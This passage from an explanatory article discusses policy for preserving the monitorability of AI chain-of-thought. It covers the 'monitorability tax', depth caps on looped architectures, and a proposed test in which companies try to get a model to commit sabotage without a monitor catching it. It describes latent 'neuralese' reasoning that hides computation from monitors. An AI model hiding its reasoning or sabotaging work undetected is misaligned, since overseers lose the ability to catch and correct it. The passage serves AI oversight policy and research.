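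The figure of 1.4 is invented. A report like this would have answered most of the questions Pachocki's statement left open, while revealing very little about how Astra works.

### Who would require the reports

OpenAI had no obligation to say anything in September. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers three ways to create one: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. It describes a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each developer may give this up for fear that a rival will do so first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, made this point in his answer to Pachocki. He wrote that others might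 go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked for an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications".

Which of the three is needed depends on what Delaney and colleagues call the "monitorability tax", which is how much developers lose by keeping reasoning readable compared with what society gains. A voluntary agreement may hold if the tax is small, but if it is large, companies will be tempted to break any agreement that nobody enforces.

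Estimates of what looping saves differ widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka says that running Nanbeige's layers twice takes almost twice as much computation as running them once, and that the saving is in memory. The two comparisons have different baselines, so both could be right. If looping also saved close to 90% of computing power in the largest models, a voluntary cap would probably not last long once it began to limit developers.

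Whatever the size of the tax, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability tests with their models and that governments start building the means to verify compliance before they have a rule to enforce. The second step matters more for a depth cap, because a government that waits for the next dispute will have no evaluators with agreed access and no counting method. An international version also had some support inside OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published five days after The Information's report, Pachocki (2026) called for international coordination and stronger safeguards.

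### Binding the outcome or the architecture

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimizers, would test trained models instead of restricting their architecture. He set out this idea in a 2026 forum post, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. ("Neuralese" is researchers' slang for latent reasoning.) A company would do its best to get a model to carry out difficult acts of sabotage, while a monitor with whatever interpretability tools the company normally uses tried to catch it. Companies would agree not to use a model internally if it succeeded without being caught.

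Hubinger argues that hidden reasoning is bad almost entirely because it makes sabotage harder to catch, so a rule should measure that difficulty directly. People who disagree about architecture could still agree on the test. Someone who thinks interpretability will make latent reasoning safe can try to show it, and a harmless looped model like Nanbeige4.2-3B would presumably pass. A company whose model is blocked can improve its monitoring or undo the change that made the model fail. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement by the companies instead of a full ban.

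One participant in the thread preferred a commitment not to train such models, mainly because of timing. A company can run Hubinger's test only on a model that exists. By then people have worked on the model for months, the company has paid for the training run and everyone wants to release it. The result will depend on judgement calls, such as how hard the testers had to try, and there will be pressure to make each one in favour of release. Undoing an architectural change means training the model again, so the company will probably settle for a partial fix. The participant also objected that such tests cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that people already know to look for, while written reasoning can reveal others.

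OpenAI's position on Astra supports this worry. In the system card published with the finished model, the company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". This commits OpenAI to an outcome, but, as Gizmodo noted, the company didn't explain how it might define the limit.

The reply to the timing argument was that a design is easier to stop once there is clear evidence against it. A company could let one model through, measure the damage and drop the design from the next training run. This seems right if the damage shows up at once. But the defender of architecture rules answered that a new design might only make hidden reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it doubles with each generation under the old design and grows 2.5 times under the new one. After one generation, the new design is ahead by

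$$\frac{2.5}{2} = 1.25$$

or 25%, and after three by

$$\left(\frac{2.5}{2}\right)^3 \approx 1.95$$

which is nearly double. The adjusted estimate of how long a task Astra can do without written reasoning runs from 8 minutes to an hour, so nobody would notice a difference of 25%. By the time the difference was obvious, the company would have built three generations of models and much of its software around the new design.

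Others in the thread disagreed about whether anyone could write the architecture rule. One thought that terms like "neuralese" were too vague for binding rules, and the specimen clause has the same problem. Another replied, in effect, that the most dangerous designs are those whose hidden computation can grow without limit, and that these can be defined precisely in mathematics. The work on serial depth mostly supports the second view, although any numerical limit on depth would still be arbitrary, and a low one would forbid harmless designs.

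The participant who favoured an architecture rule also asked why companies shouldn't adopt both that rule and Hubinger's test. A company would check the planned depth before training, when the design is still easy to change, and run Hubinger's test before anyone inside the company used the model. Astra would probably have passed the depth check, and only Hubinger's test could have taken account of how much more it can work out without writing anything down. But a team that had kept to the depth cap would be less likely to reach that test with an expensive model whose architecture it then had to defend.
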